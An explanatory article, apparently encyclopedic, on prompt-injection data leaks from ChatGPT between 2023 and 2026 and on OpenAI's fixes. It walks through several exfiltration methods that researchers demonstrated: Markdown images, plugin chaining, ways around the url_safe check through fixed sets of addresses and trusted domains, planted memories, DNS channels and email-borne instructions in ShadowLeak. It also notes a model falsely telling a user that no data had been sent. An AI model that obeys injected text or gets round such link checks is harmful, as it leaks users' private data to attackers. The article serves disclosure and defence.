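# OpenAI's response to prompt-injection data leaks in ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

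## The 2023 image-leak report that OpenAI declined to fix

Since 2023, ChatGPT has been able to read web pages, files and email for its users, and anyone who can put text in one of these can try to steer it. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that a few sentences placed there can make ChatGPT send a user's private data to a stranger. In April 2023, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak of this kind that worked through images. OpenAI declined to fix it, and the leak stayed fully open until December of that year.

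### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any page or document the user asked about as a single stream of text. It cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow and which are only material to work on. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in content the model reads, so that the model does something its user did not ask for. Researchers call the injection indirect when the instructions arrive through a web page, email or file.

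Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, credits the discovery of prompt injection to the company Preamble, which reported it to OpenAI in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. The programmer Simon Willison named it that September. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor enters database commands into a website's input. The comparison is misleading because programmers have precise guidance for preventing SQL injection, but, as Rehberger points out, nobody can give them the equivalent for prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the same view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* in December 2025, stating that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

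### How a picture carries a conversation away

A prompt injection on its own only changes what the model writes. To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to get it out (exfiltration), and ChatGPT had a very convenient one in early 2023.

ChatGPT formats its replies in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, bold type, links and images. The Markdown for an image contains a web address, and the chat program fetches the picture from that address and shows it in the reply. The address can point to any server and can have extra text added to the end, which the server receives with the request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that requesting a page also sends the website the full address, and that websites commonly log the addresses requested.

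The leak takes four steps.

1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page, or in some other text that the victim will give to ChatGPT.
2. The model reads them along with everything else and follows them. It condenses the conversation so far into a short summary, then writes a Markdown image whose address points to the attacker's server and ends with that summary.
3. The victim's browser meets the image in the reply and requests it at once, without a click.
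4. The attacker opens the server's log and reads the summary there.

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, published an early form of this attack in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. He made the image a single transparent pixel, so the victim would see almost nothing. His web page added hostile instructions to any text a visitor copied from it, and the visitor then pasted both into ChatGPT. The instructions could also tell the model to attach the invisible image to all its later answers, and in his test this sent each new question the user typed to the server.

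He acknowledged that the model's output varied between runs, so an injection that worked once might fail the next time. He found recent questions and code easy to extract but passwords and access keys very difficult, and he had not properly tested whether older messages could be extracted. When ChatGPT responded slowly, the user might also see the strange address appear on the screen letter by letter.

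The leak depends on two separate faults. The first is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text from a stranger. The second is that the chat program loads an image from a web address the model has just generated, which creates an exfiltration channel, a way to carry data out. In 2023 nobody had a fix for prompt injection, but a company could close the channel with ordinary web engineering, without changing the model. A stranger could then still distort the model's answers or misuse any other tool the model had access to, but could not extract data through images.

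### The report and OpenAI's answer

Samoilenko found the leak at the end of March 2023. Rehberger found it independently a few days later and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April. OpenAI had no bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws), so they corresponded by email, Rehberger recalled in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace the Red. According to his 2023 post *ChatGPT Plugins*, he stressed to OpenAI that ChatGPT's new plugins would let attackers exploit the leak remotely, but OpenAI told him in the end that image loading was a feature and that it planned no changes.

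Some press coverage, including TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*, says Rehberger received no response at all. His own posts show that OpenAI did respond in April. They describe a back and forth, and Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* mentions "lengthy discussions" with the company that month. OpenAI did leave some of his later messages unanswered, and the press may have confused those with the April exchange.

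The word "feature" comes from Rehberger's account, and OpenAI does not appear to have published its own reasons for the refusal. The closest thing to an explanation from those weeks is in the rules of the bug bounty that OpenAI (2023) announced on 11 April, two days after his report. The rules, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless these had a "directly verifiable security impact", on the grounds that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that can be fixed directly. That reasonably describes prompt injection, but it fits the image channel poorly, because automatic loading was a discrete behaviour with a known remedy, and a user's conversation in a stranger's server log is a readily verifiable impact. It is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI applied the bounty rules' reasoning to Rehberger's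 report.

OpenAI's first reaction did have some merit. Samoilenko himself wrote that his attack used a set of tricks, not a vulnerability, and he agreed that users were responsible for checking what they pasted. He still thought OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from replying with Markdown images.

Microsoft fixed the same problem in its chatbot, Bing Chat. Rehberger reported the leak to Microsoft on 8 April, one day before he wrote to OpenAI. Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat* demonstrates the attack with hostile text on a web page, which could be placed there in a reader's comment or an advertisement. The text took over the chatbot as soon as the user began talking to it about the page. The chatbot immediately printed a line saying that the injection had succeeded, which Rehberger had included for the demonstration. Two turns later, it leaked a secret from further down the page by putting it in the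 address of an image.

As far as Rehberger could tell from outside, Microsoft fixed the leak at least partly with a Content-Security-Policy, a rule that a website sends to the browser listing the addresses from which images may load. The list he saw contained four of Bing's own addresses. A hostile page could still make the model output an image link to another address, but the browser would refuse to load the image. Rehberger wrote at the time that Microsoft told him of the fix on 15 June, but in 2026 he dated the fix to May. By either date, Microsoft took less than ten weeks.

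With such a list, the chat program can no longer show pictures from the rest of the web. That ability may be what OpenAI meant by a feature. Rehberger responded in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* that a fix in April would have been fairly simple and taken little work, but that delay was making it harder because more and more plugins relied on ChatGPT loading images from anywhere.

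### Plugins widen the leak

When ChatGPT read only what its user typed or pasted, an attacker had to get the victim to enter the hostile text. Plugins, which OpenAI opened to a first group of users on 23 March 2023, removed that obstacle. They were third-party tools that ChatGPT could call during a conversation, for example to fetch a web page or search for flights.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), testers the company had asked to attack the system before launch found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and misuse the information they received. OpenAI let its own browsing plugin fetch pages but not submit forms, and wrote that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. The image leak needs only a fetch request, which this limit still allowed.

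Rehberger soon found that text on a web page could make ChatGPT use another plugin as well as shape its reply. When he had ChatGPT open a page through one plugin, instructions on the page made it start a flight search through Expedia's plugin without the user asking. He called this cross-plugin request forgery, after a long-known attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site or device. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* confirmed that hidden instructions in web pages and PDF files could trigger other plugins.

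Zapier's plugin could do more harm than an unwanted flight search because it could act inside a user's other accounts, including email. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes an attack Rehberger built on it. The victim asks ChatGPT to open a web page with WebPilot, a browsing plugin. The page contains instructions for the model to fetch the victim's latest email through Zapier, summarize it, and append the summary to a URL on the attacker's server. ChatGPT then has WebPilot open that URL, and the summary appears in the attacker's server log. Willison (2023) wrote on 19 May, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, that this was the first working theft of private data through plugins that he had seen.

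This attack sent data out through the browsing plugin, not an image, so a rule on images like Microsoft's would not have stopped it. OpenAI now had to worry about at least two ways data could leak from ChatGPT.

Zapier fixed the problem by adding a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. Without the login requirement, an attacker could have told ChatGPT to click the confirmation link itself. OpenAI added no similar general protection to ChatGPT, and Rehberger was still asking for one in September.

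OpenAI responded publicly in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a product announcement of 13 June. The company acknowledged that a proof-of-concept exploit had shown how untrusted data from a tool could make the model perform unintended actions. It placed the matter among "open research questions" and said it was working on these risks. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user before any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase. The announcement does not mention images. OpenAI treated the injection as the problem and left much of the protection to developers.

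OpenAI also made the advice a rule for its plugin store, saying it would reject plugins that acted without asking the user first, but it enforced the rule inconsistently. For Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger collected the descriptions of all 445 approved plugins and found that 51 used OAuth, the standard way for users to let one service act on their account at another. He tried a few of the 51 and found more that a web page could hijack. The most alarming was "Chat with Code", which worked on GitHub, where programmers store their code. A hostile page could use it to steal private code or make all of a user's private projects public. By then, he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times and received little or no feedback.

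A Reddit user described how ChatGPT had posted something to GitHub on its own, apparently by accident, while the "Chat with Code" plugin was on. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and within hours OpenAI removed the plugin for breaking the confirmation rule. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* welcomes the removal but warns that other plugins remained vulnerable. It also points to a weakness that a rule about actions can easily miss. Even a plugin that only reads private data is dangerous, because ChatGPT had several ways to pass on what the plugin read. OpenAI later withdrew plugins, and their successors let the developer decide whether an action needs the user's consent.

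In September Rehberger combined the two lines of attack. An image address can hold only a limited amount of text, and a plugin that turns a conversation into a document stores it at an address the attacker does not know. Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* describes how a hostile page can get around both limits by having ChatGPT record the whole conversation with any suitable plugin, then send out only the link to the result through a Markdown image. The attack worked with plugins that made documents, diagrams and QR codes, and with one that made a video with the stolen conversation in its subtitles. Describing the task as a backup triggered a request for extra confirmation, which Rehberger avoided by using a blander word. He sent OpenAI a draft on 23 September and received only an automated response. The post lists his April report as "won't fix".

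### A custom GPT that steals passwords

In November 2023 OpenAI let paying customers build and share their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by writing instructions for them. Rehberger built one that offered to play tic-tac-toe. Embrace the Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents* describes how it first asked the player for personal details, including an email address and a password, then sent whatever the player typed to Rehberger's server through a hidden image.

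This attack leaked data through the open image channel and needed no prompt injection. The GPT's own author wrote the hostile instructions, and ChatGPT is built to follow instructions from a GPT's author, so even a model that ignored all text from strangers would have carried them out.

OpenAI screened GPTs before publication and blocked his first version, whose instructions contained words such as "steal" and "malicious". After he changed the wording, the GPT passed the screening. He then limited access to people with the link so that it would not appear in OpenAI's planned store.

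He reported it on 13 November. OpenAI closed the ticket two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two follow-up messages. He noted that Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had already fixed similar leaks in their own chatbots. He published the demonstration on 12 December, according to SecurityWeek, which asked OpenAI for comment but printed no response. Later that month, ChatGPT's web version began checking image addresses before loading them. OpenAI did not publicly explain why it had changed its mind.

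## The url_safe link check, its bypasses and its redesign

Under the new check, when a reply contained a Markdown image, the ChatGPT page in the user's browser sent the image's address to url_safe, a function on OpenAI's server, before loading the image. If the server returned "not safe", the browser made no request to the outside site, so nothing appeared in the attacker's log. Rehberger reported on Embrace the Red that the server now rejected a test address with an email address attached. He had shown the old attack working in a live demonstration only the day before.

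Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI continued to allow images from the rest of the web and checked each URL separately, so users' safety depended on the accuracy of those checks.

### Secret criteria and unprotected apps

OpenAI kept the url_safe criteria on its server, unlike a Content-Security-Policy, which anyone can read because the browser must receive it to apply it. Outsiders could only submit addresses and note the verdicts, some of which were puzzling. An image named a.png on Rehberger's site loaded, but d.png in the same folder did not. He guessed that OpenAI might be looking addresses up in Bing's search index, and hoped it was not relying on a language model alone to decide.

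Each app also had to request the verdict itself. The web version did, but the iPhone app kept loading images without it. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI chose this design so that replies could keep appearing word by word without delay. He preferred a check on the server, which would have protected every app at once. On 21 December 2023, Willison called the fix a "half-baked solution" and expected someone to get data past it in subdomains or filenames.

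ChatGPT's phone apps lacked the url_safe check for about nine months after OpenAI introduced it. According to Embrace the Red's *AI Domination*, the iOS and macOS apps got the check only in September 2024, when OpenAI fixed an attack on ChatGPT's memory that had relied on the check being missing.

In 2024 the security company Imperva worked out part of the secret test by sending the server many different strings. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* concludes that the server mostly looked for the address in text the user had supplied, including the user's standing instructions to ChatGPT, and approved it if it was there. The string did not have to be a valid address. The rule is sound in principle, because an address already in the conversation cannot contain newly stolen data.

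As an exception, the server approved any bare domain, such as example.com, but it usually rejected unfamiliar subdomains (such as "secret" in secret.example.com), presumably because an attacker can write data there. It also accepted any subdomain of google.com and any openai.com address. These exceptions don't explain why a.png passed in Rehberger's test and d.png failed, and OpenAI may have changed the criteria in the meantime.

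### What a fixed set of addresses can carry

Even a perfect version of Imperva's rule would let data leak, because an attacker can prepare the URLs in advance and have the model choose among them. Rehberger tried this on the first day with 36 image URLs, one for each letter and digit. Nine loaded, which was enough to send "hi" to his server in two requests.

A request for one of N approved addresses reveals to the attacker which one the model picked. That choice carries log2(N) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This is about 5.2 bits per request with 36 addresses and exactly 10 with 1,024. Doubling the number of addresses adds only one bit per request, but many secrets worth stealing are short. The table gives the fewest requests that could carry a six-digit login code (19.9 bits) or a random 16-character password of lowercase letters and digits (82.7 bits).

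| Approved addresses | Bits per request | Requests for the code | Requests for the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.2 | 7 | 27 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Some of these figures assume that the model first converts the secret into a different number system, and it may get the conversion wrong. If it instead sends one digit at a time, the code takes six requests. To leak ordinary prose, an attacker could assign a common word to each of the 1,024 addresses.

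A browser keeps a copy of a picture it has just loaded and may not request it again, so "hello" can reach the attacker as "helo". It also requests several pictures at once, and the requests can arrive in any order. If both problems are at their worst, the attacker learns only which characters occur in the secret. Each of the 36 addresses is then either requested or not, so the attack yields at most 36 bits however long it runs, less than half the bits needed to recover the password.

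An attacker can avoid both problems by preparing a separate address for every character at every position. No address then repeats, and each one shows where its character belongs. The 16-character password would need 36 × 16, or 576, addresses. The security company Radware used this method in *ZombieAgent*, an attack on connected email accounts that OpenAI fixed in December 2025.

Imperva found a way to shorten the hostile instructions. Because the server accepted any string that matched part of the user's text, a single address ending in the whole alphabet also made every truncated version of it acceptable. The model could then indicate a letter by where it cut the address off. Imperva still thought OpenAI was moving in the right direction, since stealing large amounts of text unnoticed had become much harder. Rehberger had suggested making it harder still by allowing only one picture, or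 a handful, in each reply. With 36 addresses and one picture per reply, leaking the password would take 16 replies. As far as outsiders could see, OpenAI's check did not impose such limits.

### Trusted domains that strangers can use

An attacker did not need to spell out secrets where OpenAI trusted a whole domain. Rehberger reported several such domains to OpenAI in early October 2024 and presented the problem at the security conference Black Hat Europe that December. He looked for a site that url_safe approved, that accepted data in an ordinary page request, and that let the attacker see the data later.

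GitHub met only some of the three conditions. ChatGPT would open pages there, so Rehberger could use them to deliver instructions, but only Microsoft, GitHub's owner, could read the server logs. Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file-hosting service, met all three. Anyone can open an account, which gets an address under windows.net, and the account's owner can check the access log for every address requested. So the model could attach a whole passage to a single address, as in the original image leak.

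The vulnerability was still unfixed in August 2025, ten months after the report. By then it exposed more data, because ChatGPT gave the model material from the user's recent conversations at the start of a new chat. In Embrace the Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger shows a malicious document making ChatGPT send this material to his Azure account. He names apache.org as another approved domain where he could inspect the logs. He had asked OpenAI about a fix several times in the preceding month and received no update, so he published the method but withheld the injection text. He urged OpenAI to publish the list of approved domains and let business customers set their own.

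The security company Tenable found a different way to bypass the check. The server always approved bing.com addresses, and Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that forward visitors to the listed sites. Anyone who got a page into Bing's index therefore also got an approved address leading to it.

Tenable could not attach data to these forwarding addresses because changing one breaks it. Instead, it had Bing index one page for each letter and had ChatGPT spell out the data by loading the matching links in sequence. Rehberger had shown the same letter-by-letter leak in 2023.

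Tenable also had to get around a separate model that OpenAI used to read web pages for ChatGPT, which had no access to the user's memories or earlier messages. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes how a hostile comment under a blog post made this model end its summary with new instructions. The instructions then appeared in ChatGPT's own side of the conversation, and ChatGPT followed them when the user sent another message. A formatting bug let Tenable hide the instructions from the user.

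Tenable sent its full report on 10 December 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it the same day. The timeline in Tenable's advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, then lists six requests from Tenable for an update, up to 4 March 2025. The only OpenAI action it lists in that period is adding another person to the email thread. Tenable published the advisory with the flaw unresolved. In November 2025, Tenable said it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws it had found, but that several of the attacks still worked in ChatGPT 5.

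Rehberger later wrote that OpenAI had strengthened url_safe around August 2025 and that the change stopped the attacks he had shown at Black Hat and in his August posts. OpenAI explained the new design in January 2026.

### Only addresses already on the public web

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI published a post about the design and a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. OpenAI's crawler follows links across the open web and records the addresses it finds in an index. It has no access to conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to load an address on its own, OpenAI checks whether that exact address is in this index.

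If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it. If not, OpenAI either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The user can still open the link. In his Embrace the Red post about the paper, Rehberger says he believes ChatGPT also accepts any address the user types into the chat. This is convenient but risky, because people paste text they have not read closely. Samoilenko's attack in 2023 relied on people doing this.

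OpenAI gave two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Many reputable sites redirect visitors to other sites, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's server, as Tenable's Bing links did. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them. The Azure case shows another problem, because windows.net hosts files for many unrelated customers and a single verdict on the whole domain can't be right for all of them.

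Under the new rule, an Azure URL with stolen text attached fails the check, because the model has just composed it and no crawler can have encountered it before. The only guarantee OpenAI claims is that the design prevents an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. The company does not promise that a page is truthful or free of hostile instructions, or that browsing is safe in general.

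That wording also leaves out the information a server receives from any visit. The security company Permiso put instructions on web pages and asked ChatGPT, from Firefox, to summarize the pages. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* (May 2026) reports that the summaries included images that loaded automatically from outside servers, giving those servers the user's IP address, browser type and the time of the reply. Permiso did not extract any chat text this way. OpenAI marked Permiso's first report "Not Reproducible". It marked a fuller version "Not Applicable" and finally a duplicate of an earlier report.

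The design also still allows data to leak through a fixed set of addresses, which Rehberger says OpenAI's own paper points out. Anyone with a medium-sized blog probably already has 36 pages in the index. An attacker could get thousands of pages indexed and use the injected text to define what each one stands for.

He proposed that OpenAI keep a copy of each fetched page for a few minutes, or stop an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either measure would disrupt a simple alphabet with one address for each letter, because letters recur. It would have much less effect on a larger set of addresses. Two different addresses picked in order from 1,024 give 1,024 × 1,023 combinations, slightly more than a million, which is enough for any six-digit code. The index makes the attacker do more preparation and keeps the leak slow, but does not stop it.

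Anthropic protects its chatbot, Claude, with a similar rule. Claude's fetching tool opens only exact addresses that the user has entered or that its search tool has returned. In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (2026) was impressed by this design but reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in it.

By March 2026 OpenAI was calling its mechanism Safe Url. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) states that Safe Url also covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, the company's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that compiles long reports from many sources. Rehberger's remaining worry was that an OpenAI developer who did not know about the protection could build a new product without it.

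### Leaks outside the check

The security company PromptArmor had already found such a product. When a business builds an assistant on OpenAI's models, its developers can read the conversations in a log viewer on OpenAI's website. The viewer displayed replies as Markdown and loaded any images in them, even those the business's own app had blocked.

PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrates the leak with a mock tool that banks might use to verify customers. The tool combined a customer's personal details with material from the internet, some of which contained hostile instructions. The model followed them and wrote an image address that included the customer's details. A second model that screened replies caught this and flagged the conversation for review, so the app itself did not leak the details. But when a developer opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's viewer, the developer's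 browser loaded the image and sent the details to the attacker. PromptArmor found the same fault in several of OpenAI's preview and starter tools for developers.

PromptArmor reported this on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, the company that handled OpenAI's bug reports, and answered several rounds of questions. The report was closed as "Not Applicable" on 4 December. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI said it had never seen the report because Bugcrowd had handled it. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and reopened the case on 22 January 2026, with a fix under way. Six days later, OpenAI published its post on the web index.

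A similar leak appeared in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after OpenAI extended it to everyday tasks such as sorting email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how one hostile email made Codex write an image whose address was a filled-in Google Form. Loading the image submitted the form, so the attacker could read other emails from the user's inbox in the form's responses. PromptArmor reported the leak on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published on 21 May.

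Data could also leave without ChatGPT loading any web address. ChatGPT can write and run programs in an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI blocked direct internet connections from this environment but left it able to use DNS, the system that translates a name such as example.com into a server's numerical address. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains how the security company used DNS lookups to send data out. A program in the environment encodes a piece of the conversation as a subdomain of a domain the attacker owns, then looks it up. DNS servers pass the lookup along to the attacker's server, which records the name and decodes it. The attacker can send commands back in the replies, and Check Point used this to run its own programs inside the environment.

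The victim had to paste a malicious prompt, perhaps one advertised as a trick for unlocking paid features, or use a custom GPT with the instructions built in. Check Point built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a user gave it laboratory results, it sent the patient's name and its medical assessment to Check Point's server. The user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, and ChatGPT answered no because it operated on the assumption that its environment could not send data out.

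OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. In November the site covered another leak, since patched, in *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*. ChatGPT's preview of HTML pages had let chat data out even in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to block such leaks.

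## Reports about ChatGPT's memory and connected accounts

Until 2024, a user could usually get rid of a prompt injection by starting a new chat, because the hostile text stayed in the old one. In February 2024, OpenAI introduced memory, which weakened this protection by storing facts about a user, such as a name or a favourite food, and supplying them to later chats. Memory is on by default.

ChatGPT stores a memory by calling an internal tool named bio, and the words "Memory updated" then appear above its reply. When the user opens a new chat, the stored memories go into the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's first message. A memory can contain an instruction as well as a fact. If an attacker uses a web page to get an instruction stored, the model receives it in every later chat, next to OpenAI's own instructions, even if the user never opens that page again.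 Deleting the chat in which the instruction arrived does not remove it from memory. The user must delete the memory itself, as OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains.

### False memories and the macOS attack

In May 2024 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that strangers could use text to add memories to a user's ChatGPT. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT* describes three routes he tried. One was a Google Doc that the user brought into the chat through a connector, a link between ChatGPT and an outside account. ChatGPT saved every bullet point in his document as a memory. Another successful route was an uploaded image. He could store dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones.

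The attack was harder to carry out through web pages. ChatGPT fetched his test page but refused to call the memory tool, and he first suspected, wrongly, that OpenAI had blocked tools once a chat contained text from the web. When the page told ChatGPT to create a picture and save a memory, it sometimes did both. He also had some success with an instruction that took effect only when a later message from the user contained a trigger word. He concluded that OpenAI was relying on a language model to recognise the attack, and he could not see why documents and images lacked even that protection.

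OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue", which meant that it did not count as a security vulnerability.

In June Rehberger followed up with a working demonstration of data theft. It relied on the new macOS app, which loaded images without the url_safe check. Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* shows the user asking ChatGPT to look at a web page. The page plants a memory instructing ChatGPT to add an invisible image to its replies, with the conversation in the image's address. From then on, everything the user types and ChatGPT answers goes to the attacker's server, in that chat and all later ones. Rehberger added that an attacker could use the connection to send ChatGPT new instructions.

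His injection text stopped working sometime in July, but he found another that worked. OpenAI fixed the app in September with version 1.2024.247, and he presented the attack at a security conference on 20 September.

The fix stopped data from leaking through images, but a web page or document could still write memories, as Rehberger pointed out when he published. A planted memory could still feed the user misinformation or a scam in every chat. It could also leak data again once someone found another way past the link check, and Rehberger reported several within weeks.

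### Safety or security

The only wording of OpenAI's bounty rules on record from this period dates from April 2023, and OpenAI may have changed it before the May 2024 ticket. Under those rules, OpenAI excluded problems with prompts and responses that had no verifiable security impact, and asked people to report model safety problems through a separate form. TechTarget reported that OpenAI's researchers could use those reports to improve the model.

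False memories arguably belong in that category. The memory tool worked as designed, storing what the model gave it. The error was that the model treated a sentence in a document as the user's request, which programmers can't patch the way they would a faulty login page. OpenAI also couldn't block ChatGPT from saving memories from documents without losing something useful, since people do ask it to remember things from them. The May report also showed no data leaving the account, and the user could see the "Memory updated" notice and delete the entry.

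Rehberger objected that the attack damaged the integrity of data stored in the user's profile and affected all future conversations. He considered an attacker's ability to add or erase that data a security vulnerability that had "nothing to do with" model safety.

Rehberger's objection fits the 2023 wording better than OpenAI's label does. A stored memory is a record in the user's account, not a prompt or a response, and anyone could verify the damage by opening the settings page. The programme covered ChatGPT and "all other functionality", according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI launched a bug bounty program*, so memory was presumably in scope. OpenAI later defined security vulnerabilities in much the same terms as Rehberger. Its policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known software flaws, covers flaws that could compromise the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of its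 systems and data (OpenAI, 2025). But the policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour, so OpenAI could still argue that a planted memory counts as model behaviour.

The rules' explanation that model safety issues are not discrete bugs with direct fixes supports the label better. The model's tendency to mistake outside text for instructions does lack a direct fix, but Rehberger had proposed specific safeguards around the model. He suggested that ChatGPT stop calling tools automatically once outside text entered a chat, or ask the user before deleting all memories. By 2025, OpenAI had built a restriction of this kind between memory and connectors.

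OpenAI's handling of the two reports suggests that, in practice, its decision to issue a fix depended on whether data had been shown to leave ChatGPT. It treated the planted memory alone as a matter for the people who train the model, but fixed the attack chain once Rehberger showed data reaching a server.

### Tenable's planted memories

Tenable had passed hostile instructions to ChatGPT through SearchGPT, the separate model that read web pages for it. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that instructions sent this way could also make ChatGPT save memories. Denying SearchGPT access to memories did not prevent this, because ChatGPT read SearchGPT's answer and could still call the memory tool.

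The planted memory contained an instruction to leak private information in every response, using the approved Bing links that Tenable had found. Tenable built a humorous website about its own team, under the name LLM Ninjas, and got it into ChatGPT's search results. The site showed the hostile instructions only when SearchGPT visited. Asking ChatGPT about the team was then enough to trigger an injection, so the victim did not have to name a hostile page.

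Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and received an automatic referral to Bugcrowd. On 30 December it explained that it could not use that platform, and OpenAI's support replied that it could help only through the bounty programme. The advisory does not give Tenable's reason, but the programme's 2023 rules barred researchers from publishing what they submitted, which would have been a problem for a company that publishes advisories. Later that day an OpenAI employee confirmed that Tenable was writing to the right address, and Tenable sent the full report. OpenAI added another person to the conversation on 3 January 2025. The timeline then lists six requests for an update, the last on 16 March, and no replies.

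The advisory's solution entry still read "A solution has yet to be deployed" in October 2026. This is weak evidence that the flaw remains, since Tenable may never have updated the page. In November 2025 Tenable showed three of its four demonstrations working in ChatGPT 5, but showed the memory attack only on the older 4o model. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* reports that OpenAI patched some of the findings, but does not quote the company or say whether the memory flaw was among them.

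OpenAI responded much faster to another flaw Tenable reported, which could also be used to plant a memory. A link to ChatGPT's website could contain a prompt, which ChatGPT submitted as soon as the user clicked the link. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) includes a sample link with a prompt telling ChatGPT to answer only "yes" from now on and to save that instruction in memory. Tenable reported the flaw on 15 April 2025, and a week later OpenAI was testing a fix on 1% of users. In May, Tenable found that the problem persisted, and OpenAI asked it for ideas. In July, OpenAI said it had improved its link check and was using the information browsers send about where a request came from to protect against automatic submission.

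This flaw was in the website, so engineers could fix it without changing the model, and it fits the bounty rules' idea of a discrete bug. Severity may also explain some of the difference in speed, since Tenable rated the link flaw high and the memory flaw medium.

### ShadowLeak and the Gmail inbox

Connectors gave attackers a second store of private data to target, and anyone could put hostile text into it by sending the user an email. In June 2025 Radware demonstrated this risk in Deep Research, which can read a user's Gmail while working on a single request for up to half an hour.

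Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that begins with an email about a company restructuring. The email contains instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and submit them to a supposed staff lookup page that the attacker controls. The attacker can hide these instructions as white text on a white background. The attack takes effect only when the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails. The agent then reads the attacker's email along with the others and sends the details out.

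Radware needed several attempts to make the attack work. The agent refused to send personal data to an outside address, even when the email claimed that the user had asked for it. Naming the agent's own browsing tool worked some of the time, and telling the agent to retry after a failure improved the rate, but it sometimes opened the address without attaching the data. Radware solved this by having the email tell the agent to convert the details to Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as a string of letters and digits. The agent accepted the email's claim that this was a security measure, although anyone who knows how to reverse Base64 can read the data.

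Earlier leaks through images passed through the victim's browser, but in this attack OpenAI's servers made the request, so neither the user nor an employer monitoring its network could see it. Radware also found no restriction like url_safe on the addresses the agent could open.

Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, reports that the final version of its attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. OpenAI gives a success rate of 50% in its 2026 post on designing agents, for an attack that outside researchers had reported. The post reprints part of the attack email, and the wording matches the email Radware published. The two companies may have tested different versions, because Radware had several and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report. Even a 50% success rate is a serious problem, because an attacker can send more emails for free.

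Radware reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to The Record (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*) that the report had come through the bounty programme, and said the company was continually making its models more robust against prompt injection. Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw. OpenAI's policy is generally not to assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, so the public often learns that such a flaw has been fixed only from the researchers who reported it.

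### ZombieAgent gets round two defences

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could open an address only exactly as it had received it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, this was a response to attacks that had the model attach stolen data to a link. Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, used a hostile email that contained a ready-made address for each character, and had ChatGPT spell out the data by opening those addresses in order.

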